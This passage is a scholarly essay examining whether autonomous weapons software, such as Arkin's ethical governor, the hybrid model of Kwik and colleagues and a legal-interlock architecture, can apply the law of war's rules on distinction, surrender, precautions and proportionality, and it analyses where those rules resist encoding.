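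In the first of two detailed scenarios, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery. The controller proposed an attack. The evidence generator posted, among other things, that the drone had identified the target and that the target was a group of soldiers inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The governor fetched the active constraints and tested the prohibitions first. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the cultural-property prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. It also reported which constraint had caused the refusal, so that the planning software or a commander could try something else.

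In the second, harder scenario, the drone found a convoy in the other kill zone, with the hospital close by to the west, the apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor then had to estimate the damage that particular ways of attacking would cause.

For this it used a table of weapon effects, with figures that the researchers made up for the purpose.

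| Weapon | Chance of neutralising a small convoy | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search begins with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which it would neutralise the target. It discards any point that would violate a prohibition, such as one that puts the hospital inside the circle of structural damage. For the rest it calculates what the researchers call "carnage", an estimate built from structural damage and from casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces, and it keeps the point with the least. (Only the civilian part of this total counts in the legal test of proportionality.)

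The governor then uses a second table to determine whether the remaining damage is acceptable for this target. The table sets the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5, against the level of collateral damage.

| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
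| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The researchers rated targets in the area at 2, so the governor could allow only low damage. It found a release point from which the GBU-12 would damage neither building, and it permitted the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

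The second table contains nearly all of the proportionality judgement. The researchers described its values as purely hypothetical, and they did not claim to have found the right ones. Still, the table's form has consequences of its own. No level of damage in it would stop an attack on a target rated 5, whereas the legal rule has no class of target for which civilian harm cannot be excessive. (Whether experts agree on what belongs in such a table is a separate problem.)

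The software's search also falls short of the duty to minimise civilian harm in the choice of weapon, because it moves to a less effective weapon only if the current one cannot produce an acceptable result. It tried the GBU-12 first and found an acceptable release point, so it never compared that bomb with the Hellfire, which would have spared the taxi unless it was within about twenty feet of the impact. A commander might have good reason to reject the Hellfire, since one missile had only a 20 per cent chance of success, but the drone was carrying four. If their chances were independent, firing all four would have given about a 59 per cent chance of neutralising the convoy.

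The way the software protects buildings has a similar gap. It checks whether they fall within the 500-foot radius of structural damage, but by its own figures noncombatants can die up to 2,000 feet from the impact. An apartment building 600 feet away would therefore pass the building test. The casualty estimate should catch the danger to its residents, but only if someone has entered the number of people at home.

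The design does handle one legal duty well. The governor rebuilds its evidence and repeats its checks each time the controller proposes a response, so a change in the scene before a weapon is released can change its decision. This resembles the duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is wrong. If an enemy surrenders or is wounded, the algorithm also reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner, though another part of the robot has to recognise the surrender.

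The published algorithm omits other precautions. It searches over weapons, targeting patterns and release points, but not over the timing of the attack, and it has no step for issuing a warning. In the market case, it could have rejected the shell and requested a new plan, but a person would have had to think of waiting until six.

### Arkin's other three components

The governor acts at the last moment, after the controller has proposed an attack. Arkin wanted to supplement it with three other components. The abstract of his 2007 report, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, lists them alongside the suppression of unethical behaviour.

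Ethical behavioural control builds the constraints into the controller itself, so that it would seldom propose an unlawful attack. The 2009 demonstration deliberately left this out. In a deployed robot, the governor would be a second check on an already restrained controller.

The ethical adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that does this using "guilt", a quantity in the software that does not require the robot to feel anything. According to the New York Times, as relayed in Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, the adaptor compares the destruction a weapon was expected to cause with the destruction it caused. If the difference pushes the guilt level past a threshold, the robot stops using that weapon. This could limit similar mistakes, but only after the first has done its damage, and only if the robot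 can tell how much damage there was. The adaptor may also alter the constraint set, but Arkin and colleagues do not want it to do so during a mission. Operators must see and understand any such change before the next mission.

Before a mission, the responsibility advisor requires the operator to confirm that he has trained on the system, say when, and confirm that he knows of any changes to the legal prohibitions since then. He then reads each obligation that authorises lethal force, with its justification, and ticks a box to accept it. The software also shows him similar past missions, with expert ethicists' opinions on whether they were right. Only then can he give the final authorisation. Arkin and colleagues want the operator to understand what he is accepting, but ticking a box doesn't prove that he does, and a tired officer with forty boxes to tick may read very few of them.

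The advisor also handles overrides. Arkin and colleagues think the robot should follow the laws of war strictly and never set them aside on its own. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, however, they let a human commander override a constraint in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", once the commander has been warned and has explicitly accepted responsibility. This may be wise, since the constraints could be wrong in a case nobody foresaw, but it means the governor restrains only people who cannot authorise an override.

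### Learned estimates and written tests

Arkin's team assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, and concentrated on how to use the identifications. The 2022 design by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, is a hybrid in which the machine would handle more of the problem. Trained models, probably deep neural networks, would find possible attacks, predict their results and score them. A separate set of explicit rules would then apply the legal tests to the scores.

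Kwik and colleagues give a legal reason for this division. Commanders and investigators need to see whether an attack passed each test, so the tests must be open to inspection. The law is much less strict about how a commander estimates military advantage or civilian harm, and lawyers often describe these estimates as subjective. Kwik and colleagues infer that a machine may use less transparent methods to make these estimates.

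They take their sequence of tests from the targeting cycle, the routine that the United States and NATO use to plan attacks. Staff analyse the goal, then the possible targets, then the available weapons. They then assign weapons to targets, carry out the attack and assess the result. Staff test for distinction mainly when they analyse targets, and for proportionality and ways to minimise harm mainly when they analyse weapons. They repeat the tests in more detail until the weapon can no longer be recalled. A product might need only part of this sequence. A decision-support system could rank targets and estimate collateral damage, while a missile might run only the proportionality test.

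The scoring starts with human annotators. They look at possible results of attacks and give each a number for every relevant value, such as military advantage or civilian life. A model learns from these examples to score results that it has not seen. Another model estimates how likely each result is. The expected score of a decision *D* in a situation *S* is then the average over its possible results *r*, weighted by their probabilities:

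E(*D*) = Σ P(*r* | *S*, *D*) × score(*r*).

Doing this for civilian harm gives a number, IH (incidental harm), and doing it for military advantage gives another, MA. Under the proportionality test, an attack is legal if IH/MA ≤ *p* and illegal otherwise. Kwik and colleagues do not specify a value for *p*.

The officer watching the market could apply this method as follows, using invented figures. Suppose the heavy shell has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and killing four shoppers, and a 30 per cent chance of missing it and killing eight. The expected harm is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 deaths. If destroying the launcher now is worth 10 points of advantage and missing it is worth nothing, the expected advantage is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Similar calculations for the other options might give these results.

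| Option | IH | MA | IH/MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy shell now | 5.2 | 7.0 | 0.74 |
| Smaller missile in forty minutes | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.19 |
| Heavy shell after six | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Firing the shell now is illegal if *p* is 0.5 and legal if *p* is 0.8. An investigator could reconstruct this step perfectly and still learn little about whether the attack was justified, because the difficult judgements are in the 5.2 and the 7, which come from the opaque half of the machine, and in *p*, which someone has to set.

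A lawful attack must also pass a test for minimising harm. In this design, an option passes if its ratio of harm to advantage is lower than that of every other option. Here, waiting until six passes because it harms nobody. But if the officer's orders require an expected advantage of at least 5, waiting fails the separate filter that Kwik and colleagues include for such goals. The smaller missile meets the goal and is proportionate, but it fails the minimising test because waiting has a lower ratio. An attack must pass every test, and as they describe the modules, each test covers the full list of options. The machine would therefore recommend no attack, although a careful lawyer may well advise using the smaller missile.

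The designers could repair this by removing options that fail the commander's goals before comparing the rest. Using a ratio can also favour attacks that kill more civilians, which is harder to fix. Suppose one attack is expected to kill six civilians for an advantage of 12, and another is expected to kill two for an advantage of 3. The formula prefers the first because its ratio is lower, 0.5 against 0.67, even though it is expected to kill three times as many people. Kwik and colleagues point out that the law does not make commanders give up too much military advantage to reduce harm, which is a fair reason to include advantage in the formula. But Article 57 refers to minimising civilian losses, and a ratio is only one way of combining that duty with military success.

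Even the simplest of their formulas shows how easily encoding a rule can add something to it. The formula is meant for choosing between two targets, *x* and *y*, that offer a similar advantage. It selects *x* if the advantages are about equal and *x* does less harm, and otherwise it selects *y*. This works when the advantages are similar. When they are not, the treaty's rule does not apply, but the formula still selects *y*, so swapping the two names reverses the choice. A weapon would run only the formula, although the surrounding explanation makes the intended meaning plain and any programmer could easily correct the error.

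The design still has clear advantages over the 2009 governor. It treats timing as a feature of a decision, so waiting until six can be an option. It also compares different weapons and targets. It keeps harm and advantage, the quantities that the legal tests share, in one place, which makes it easier to see how one test depends on another. Finally, it checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, in case the weapon's earlier legal review missed the ban.

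Kwik and colleagues propose a structure for the system but did not build it, and they make no claim about how feasible each module would be. They concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect earlier success with easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones. Under their proposal, engineers would measure the accuracy of the learned half for each intended use, while lawyers and logicians would verify the rules.

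### Checking the machine's authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that when a software agent moves money or releases a weapon, existing technical protocols can establish that it had access to the system, but not under whose legal authority it acted. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which covers banks and government departments as well as armed forces, would register every AI system and tie it to an identified legal person. "Smart legal instruments", legal documents that pair ordinary text with clauses a machine can run, would set out what the system may do. A component called the legal interlock would check each governed act against those clauses before the system carried it out.

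The interlock returns one of four verdicts. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to the control plane, a central service that holds the system's current legal status. It escalates when the clauses require a human decision or do not settle the matter.

For a weapon, the instruments would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner would write the plan in the normal military format and attach machine-readable rules to individual paragraphs. The plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for certain classes of attack. Some clauses would run on a dedicated chip inside the weapon, which could block an attack even if the weapon lost contact with its base.

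The worked example is a fictional exercise in which an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where its radio link is likely to fail. Four clauses run on the chip and test every manoeuvre, with or without the link. Two others run on the control plane, which applies them to the drone's records after contact returns. That may be good enough for a rescue drone. On an armed drone, a clause that runs after contact returns can reveal an unlawful attack but not prevent it. An order to stop also takes effect only when it reaches the drone, though the drone's authority lapses at limits of area and time that the plan sets in advance. If an attack needs two officers' approvals and the link is down, the drone must either hold its fire or rely on approvals that the officers gave before they knew the circumstances.

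In the hybrid model, a neural network that overestimates military advantage can push an unlawful attack below the threshold *p*. Blycha and colleagues address this weakness with a rule in their architecture. They would let a learned component at the interlock restrict what a system may do, ask for another approval or refer the act to a person, but never turn a denial into permission. An error in that component could still stop a lawful attack or fail to stop an unlawful one.

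The rule does not guarantee that the facts the clauses depend on are correct. If a clause permits attacks on rocket launchers, recognition software still has to identify whether a truck is a rocket launcher. The architecture would refuse sensor data whose origin or integrity it could not verify. This would help against an enemy who tampers with the images, but the software could still mistake a fruit truck in an authentic image for a rocket launcher.

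Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out much of the law. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgements of distinction and proportionality that decide whether an attack is lawful, and software may only inform them. So the interlock mainly checks whether an attack is within its orders and has the right approvals. This aim is more limited than Arkin's and probably more achievable, because the people who write the orders can choose terms that a machine can test.

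### What the prototypes have shown

The designs differ most in how much they expect someone else to supply.

| Design | What the machine computes | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor, 2009 prototype | Whether any constraint applies; the damage from each release point; the final permission or refusal | The target's identity; the certainty threshold; the map of protected sites; the military necessity score; weapon effects; the table of acceptable damage |
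| Hybrid model of Kwik and colleagues | The available attacks and their likely results; scores for harm and advantage; each legal test | Intelligence about the scene; the annotators' scores; the commander's goals; the threshold *p* |
| Architecture of Blycha and colleagues | Whether an act fits the clauses and has the required approvals; a record of each verdict | The judgements of distinction and proportionality; the drafting of the clauses; the facts about the target |

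The hybrid model would compute the most, but it is only a proposal. The 2026 architecture also lacks published results. Blycha and colleagues describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification. When they wrote, they had a simulation under way to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture. To support putting rules outside an AI model, they cite Kereopa-Yorke and Praino's evaluation of software that checks a language model's advice to the public sector. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the software improved the performance of all four models tested. But Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limited their recommendations to single exchanges of advice and excluded systems that act with much autonomy.

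Of the three, only the governor has a published prototype that processed attacks, all in a simulator. The prototype was given the location of a group of soldiers in a cemetery and a prohibition covering cemeteries, and it blocked the attack. Given the positions of a convoy, a hospital and an apartment building, it found a release point that met its constraints. This supports part of the claim that code can enforce the law, because the controller proposed an attack each time and could not carry it out without the governor's permission. It also provides evidence that programmers can encode some prohibitions, at least in simplified form. The demonstration did not test whether a drone could recognise soldiers or a funeral, or whether anyone could estimate the casualties correctly.

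How the governor treats missing facts may matter more than how it treats known ones. Its certainty threshold acts as a version of the law's presumption of civilian status for the target, but the governor seems to have no such presumption for the surroundings. A prohibition blocks an attack only when the evidence makes its condition true. If a new clinic is missing from the map, the evidence generator has no basis for posting that the target is near one, so the governor treats the condition as false and the prohibition as satisfied.

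Recognition errors get through the governor in the same way. Suppose a drone flies over 500 groups of civilian lorries in a month, and its software confidently mistakes one group in fifty for an enemy convoy. The governor would receive ten false targets. It would block any that were outside the kill zones, near a protected site it knew about, or impossible to attack without too much damage to other people or buildings. It would permit the rest, because its rules require it to engage enemy convoys and its damage estimate would count the lorry drivers as combatants.

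## Which legal rules can a machine apply?

In the case of the lorries, the order to engage enemy convoys was clear, but the recognition software made an error that better cameras might prevent. Even with an accurate picture of a scene, a machine can still get the law wrong, because legal rules differ greatly in the information needed to apply them. Some require little more than a map and a position, while others depend on what a person is doing and why.

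### A hospital, with and without a mortar

The air force planner's lock, which stops his missiles from arming near protected sites, is a very simple legal check. For a listed hospital, it only has to compare the missile's aim point with the hospital's coordinates.

Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital can lose its protection if people use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Nursing wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does storing small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed over.

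A programmer can write all this as a series of branches, but the machine still has to determine which branch applies. A mortar firing from the courtyard is clearly a harmful act. A man on the roof with binoculars might be directing artillery or looking out for the next ambulance. Rifles stacked in a corridor are permitted if they came from patients, but not if they belong to a platoon sleeping downstairs, and they look the same either way. How long a warning should run depends on how many patients can't walk.

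The programmer could leave out the exceptions, so that the missile never strikes a listed hospital. This version is stricter than the law, so it cannot make an attack unlawful, and the army can leave the decision about the mortar to a person. Many prohibitions can be simplified this way. But an autonomous weapon also needs a description of what it may attack, and simplifying that description can easily lead the weapon to kill people whom the law protects.

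### Protection that depends on conduct

People can gain or lose protection within seconds. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a soldier is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or ill. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Attacking him is banned whenever the attacker should recognise his condition, so a sincere mistake is not always an excuse.

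In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2026) rejects some critics' argument that a machine would have to read minds to respect surrender. He replies that the treaty requires the person surrendering to make his intention clear, which he can do by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, waving a white flag or calling out. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and he cites claims that South Korean sentry guns already recognise several signs of surrender. This is a good answer for the ordinary gestures.

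It helps less with wounds, because the legal test is whether someone can still defend himself. A soldier who has lost a leg may still be firing, and one with no visible injury may be unconscious. Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, under which courts judge a combatant on the information reasonably available to him at the time. The rule is named after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each man before he shoots, but the pilot of a jet strafing the same trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot.

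Wood insists that a weapon's limitations are not an excuse, and that they restrict where a commander may use it. This partly addresses the concern that an army could benefit from buying worse cameras if the Rendulic rule were applied to machines.

Direct participation in hostilities is even harder for a machine to judge. According to Wood, the acts that can make civilians lose their protection while they do them include serving as a lookout, calling in mortar strikes by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs. In drone footage, a woman on a phone looks the same whether she is reporting a tank's position or asking when her brother will be home. Telling the difference would require data on what she is saying, whom she is talking to, or at least whether shells tend to land after she calls, which a sharper image would not provide.

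### Rules, standards and the edges of words

A rule settles most of a decision in advance, while a standard leaves much of it to the person who applies it. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. The most disputed standard in the law of war is the ban on excessive civilian harm. In the law on hospitals, the requirement to warn is close to a rule, but the "reasonable" time limit is a standard. A programmer can turn the time limit into a rule by writing "two hours". The machine will then apply that limit without error, but two hours will be too long for an empty clinic and far too short for an intensive care ward.

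Rules are also uncertain at the edges, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called their "open texture". As Brian Bix explains Hart's view, people agree on how to apply a general term in plain cases, where it seems to need no interpretation. In a "penumbra" of other cases, people have reasons both for and against using the term, and no convention settles the matter.

The term "open texture" goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who thought all language was open-textured. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. The answer matters to a programmer because, if the trouble were only in the words, better definitions would remove much of it. But Hart also thought that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they never imagined.

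Surrender to a drone is a case of this kind. The diplomats who wrote Article 41 in the 1970s could picture a soldier walking towards enemy troops with his hands up. But a soldier alone in a field might see a small armed drone above him, drop his rifle and press his palms together. He may be surrendering or only pleading, and no enemy troops are within two miles to take him prisoner. If the drone turns back for a new battery, he may pick up the rifle and rejoin his unit. One lawyer could say he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and another that he has not yet put himself in anyone's power.

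Hart considered open texture an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly when something new turns up. Software that holds a fixed list of gestures lacks this advantage. It will classify the man in the field by its programmers' definition of surrender, even if they never thought about drones.

### Schieman's three difficulties

Kevin Schieman of the United States Military Academy thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law because they are so good at following rules themselves. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) assumes that an autonomous weapon could be ethical only if it could follow the law, and describes three difficulties in building one that can.

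He calls one of them heterogeneity, meaning that laws vary in how abstract they are and may require, permit or forbid. At one extreme, a computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" is so concrete that nobody could understand it without knowing how to apply it. At the other, "Treat people with respect" covers countless situations and lists none of them. Laws fall at many points in between. Arkin's prototype already used labels to sort requirements from prohibitions, so that is not a serious obstacle. The more abstract laws are difficult because somebody has to work out what they require in each new case.

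The meaning of legal terms is another difficulty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and Schieman points out that this duty depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". He cites research by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, who found that people ordinarily use the word with social norms and the particular context in mind. Its meaning may therefore differ between communities with different norms. Two allied air forces could encode the same sentence in good faith, and their drones could still behave differently over the same town.

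Schieman's remaining difficulty is global reasoning, because soldiers hardly ever apply a law on its own. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interpreted this as banning assassination and the offer of rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", which few readers would guess from the wording. A machine therefore needs both the text and its current interpretation, which changes over time.

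His best example concerns medical vehicles. The First Geneva Convention establishes the red cross and red crescent as marks of protected medical staff and vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be used for life-saving care. Commanders allowed this because the enemy had often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. But the Convention is meant to help the wounded, and a wounded man in an unmarked pick-up needs help as much as one in an ambulance. To judge the case well, a soldier has to weigh the Convention, its purpose, his orders and the enemy's habits together.

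Schieman may even concede too much to those rules of engagement. An emblem makes a vehicle's protection visible but does not create it. The wounded men inside may be out of the fight, and a civilian pick-up does not become a military objective just because it has no red cross. A program with only the rule about emblems would find no cross and therefore no prohibition. It would also need the rules on wounded fighters and civilian objects, and some way to find out who is in the pick-up.

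Schieman still does not conclude that the task is impossible. He has some sympathy with the idea that a machine could learn to comply from examples of lawful conduct, without any statement of the law. But he worries that it would learn something very close to the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps a ban with unknown exceptions, and that nobody could look inside to check. He adds that such systems do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. He was writing when ChatGPT was new, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, so this point needs fresh evidence. The worry about unknown exceptions is less dated, because a machine can pass a thousand tests while following a rule with an exception that none of them covered.

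Writing the ban out explicitly, as Kwik and his colleagues do in their hybrid design, removes only part of this worry, because the neural network that decides who counts as a civilian could still contain unknown exceptions.

### Three ways to get the pick-up wrong

A drone that wrongly attacks the unmarked pick-up could have failed for different reasons. Dust may have hidden the stretcher from its sensor. Or the camera may have clearly shown the stretcher with six rifles beside it, and the rule may be too vague to settle whether the truck was rescuing the wounded or collecting weapons. Or the truck may clearly have been carrying wounded men and no rifles, but the programmers had listed only marked vehicles as protected and left out the exception for unmarked vehicles carrying the wounded.

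Better sensors would fix only the first of these failures. They would show the drone the six rifles clearly, but lawyers would still disagree about the truck. More training data would not resolve that disagreement, because the people labelling the examples would disagree too. Somebody with the authority to do so has to choose a reading of the rule, or the machine has to pass such cases to a person.

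Programmers can add a missing exception in minutes once they know about it, but the machine's output doesn't show that anything is missing. It may correctly report, with 99 per cent confidence, that the truck has no red cross. Vagueness is easier to find in advance because lawyers who review test cases will argue about them, whereas a missing exception is discovered only if somebody thinks of the case or after the weapon has killed someone.

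A single accuracy figure for a targeting system can hide these differences. If testers score the drone only on whether it correctly labels vehicles as marked or unmarked, it could get a perfect score and still attack the wounded.

### Did machines lack judgement in 2020, and do they still?

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) accepted that machines might already be better than people at observing and recognising things. But distinction also takes judgement based on an awareness of the situation, and he thought machines were much worse than people at this. He concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, presented to a United Nations meeting, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) similarly argued that military rules,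 unlike the rules in an algorithm, always need interpretation in a particular situation.

Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, divide scholars into "techno-pessimists", who say autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law, and "techno-optimists", who expect that they will and that this could make war less violent. Winter's conclusion fits neither camp because he tied it to the technology of 2020. The research he cites includes neural networks that learned to play Atari games and Go, and one that screened for breast cancer, each of which did one well-defined job. Large models can now describe a scene, suggest several explanations for it and relate them to a written rule, so it is no longer safe to assume that a machine cannot take context into account.

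A machine may not have to judge the way a person does. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law of war because machines lack human understanding. If a drone holds its fire whenever it should, the people it spares have little reason to care whether it understands why.

Part of Winter's argument still holds even as machines get better at reasoning. Neither a brilliant lawyer nor a brilliant machine would know what the woman on the phone was saying just by watching her. A model that reasons well in a data centre may also be too large to run on a cheap munition whose radio link the enemy is jamming. And a model that explains the law of surrender well may still fail to recognise a surrender through smoke, from a moving aircraft, when the enemy gains from deceiving it. Winter's factual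 premise is much weaker than it was, but only tests under such conditions could show that it has become false.

### Choosing the place, the time and the target

Wood's main reply to critics such as Winter is that distinction governs attacks and the people who make them, an argument that does not depend on better machines. A rifle or a hand grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, but the law places the duty on the person using it, who must direct it at a lawful target. A commander with an autonomous weapon must therefore ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its likely mistakes would harm civilians in the particular place where it will be used.

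A commander's choice of where and when to use a weapon can make a very simple machine lawful. A missile that homes in on radar signals does not need to recognise surrender if the only radars in range belong to air defences. A ship's last line of defence can select incoming missiles by their speed and heading. Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons might mistake a digger for a tank, but a commander can keep them away from building sites. The commander exercises the judgement that Winter found missing in the machine, and does so before launch.

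Even the meaning of a weapon's error rate depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a recogniser labels fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 people in a trench system, 980 of them fighters, it would flag 931 fighters and 1 civilian. Among 1,000 people in a town, 20 of them fighters, the same recogniser would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so most of the people it selected would be civilians. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) warns against treating reliability as a simple measure, and this difference is one reason to accept that warning.

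In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow defends the intuition that autonomous targeting is wrong in itself, but concedes that the ethical case for using it in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

The type of target matters because the law recognises some objects as military by their nature and others only by their location, purpose or use. A military base is military by nature, while a school becomes military only while an army is using it, perhaps as a headquarters for a week. States and experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted thought that a weapon could rely more on technical indicators, the features its sensors can detect, for targets that are military by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit autonomous weapons to such targets. This would exclude the school, which looks the same after the headquarters moves out and the pupils return.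 Limiting how long a weapon operates also helps, because the commander's knowledge of an area becomes outdated as the use of objects changes.

Limits on place can be abused, however. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states would presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting is a lawful target, which other states and campaign groups dispute. A commander may have good evidence that an area contains no civilians, but drawing a box on a map does not provide it. People who are old, ill or stubborn often stay behind when a battle reaches their town.

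Wood applies his argument to an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably and carried weapons less reliably. It will kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it will mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and that the attacker must normally use the drone because it will kill fewer civilians.

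One objection is that the bomb kills the secretary incidentally, whereas the drone selects her and shoots her. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense. The commander carries out the attack, and he directs both weapons at the headquarters. This is a serious argument, and the drone may spare a secretary whom the bomb would have killed. But under it, mistakes about who is a civilian count as expected side effects, which a commander may accept if the target is valuable enough. For a very important headquarters, a much less accurate recogniser would also be acceptable. The duty to verify targets and the presumption of civilian status would then do little to protect the people inside, even though the drone encounters them one at a time.

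If the drone in Wood's example can find every soldier by his clothes, its weapon detector adds only the cleaners and secretaries to its targets, so the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to switch the detector off. Wood acknowledges in a note that the law forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will survive, and that an autonomous weapon must therefore either be able to recognise people who are out of the fight or avoid the problem, for example by striking only once. Wood's drone goes from room to room, so it will meet soldiers who have had time to raise their hands, but it recognises only clothes and weapons.

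### Holding fire when in doubt

Where fighters wear no uniforms, Wood turns to the doubt rule. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person must be considered a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. In *Targeting People*, Brehm (2019) states the duty more broadly, requiring an attacker to presume a person protected if there is any doubt that he is a legitimate target. Her version would also cover the soldier who may be unconscious.

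Wood's cautious machine would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. It would check whether a person was armed and using the weapon in a way that made them a lawful target, such as aiming it at friendly troops or protected people. This test avoids having to define participation exactly. A drone using it would not attack the woman on the phone, whatever she was saying. As Arkin argued, a robot can also wait in situations where a soldier who waited might die.

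A stricter check also lets many real fighters escape. Suppose that in the same town of 20 fighters and 980 civilians, a much stricter setting flags only one civilian in a thousand but finds only 40 per cent of the fighters. The weapon would then select 8 fighters and about 1 civilian. Twelve fighters would escape, and about one in nine of the people it selected would still be a civilian. Wood's check would miss lookouts, spotters with phones and a man burying a bomb beside the road if they carried no guns. The bomb may then kill soldiers or bus passengers. An enemy who learns how the weapon works will also give more of these jobs to people without guns.

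The doubt rule works only if the machine classifies a case as doubtful. It handles poor visibility fairly well, because dust over the stretcher should lower the machine's confidence. It can handle vagueness if the designers have marked the disputed cases as doubtful in advance. But it does almost nothing about exceptions that nobody listed. Suppose a shopkeeper points a shotgun at looters during a lull in the battle. He is armed and aiming at civilians, so he meets both parts of Wood's check. Defending his shop against thieves is not taking part in hostilities, but unless a programmer has anticipated this kind of case, the machine won't classify it as doubtful and the rule won't stop it from firing.

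## Is there an agreed answer on proportionality to encode?

Programmers can fix the shopkeeper case once somebody points it out, because lawyers would agree that he is a civilian defending his shop. Correcting a proportionality test requires the same kind of agreement, because engineers need a set of right answers to check its results against.

### Two quantities without a common unit

In the hybrid design of Kwik and colleagues, the heavy shell fired at the market had an expected harm of 5.2 deaths and an advantage of 7 points. Unlike the deaths, the points have meaning only on the scale the annotators happened to use. If the annotators had scored advantage out of 100 instead of 10, the ratio of harm to advantage would have been 0.074 instead of 0.74, and someone would have had to change the threshold *p* to match.

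A better scale would not remove the difficulty. Destroying the launcher protects a brigade from rockets for an afternoon, while other attacks open a road, delay a retreat or kill an officer whom the enemy can replace in a month. A commander may be able to rank these gains without knowing how many civilian deaths any of them could justify. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. People can still compare such values in extreme cases, and almost everyone would agree that killing two hundred civilians to stop one sniper is excessive. It is much harder to judge whether killing five to destroy a rocket launcher is excessive.

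The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says we lack a coefficient by which to multiply a target's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, he says nobody can tell us what that coefficient should be.

The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests using lives as the common unit where possible. His reply is printed with a Hebrew research report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. Suppose the officer's staff expect the launcher to kill three of her soldiers before the market closes. She could then weigh three soldiers against about five shoppers. This is clearer than weighing points against deaths, but she would still have to decide how much risk soldiers should bear to spare civilians, and the treaty gives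 no rate for that either. Kremnitzer also recommends asking how many deaths among our own civilians we would accept if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. The question may expose bias, but two honest people could still give different numbers.

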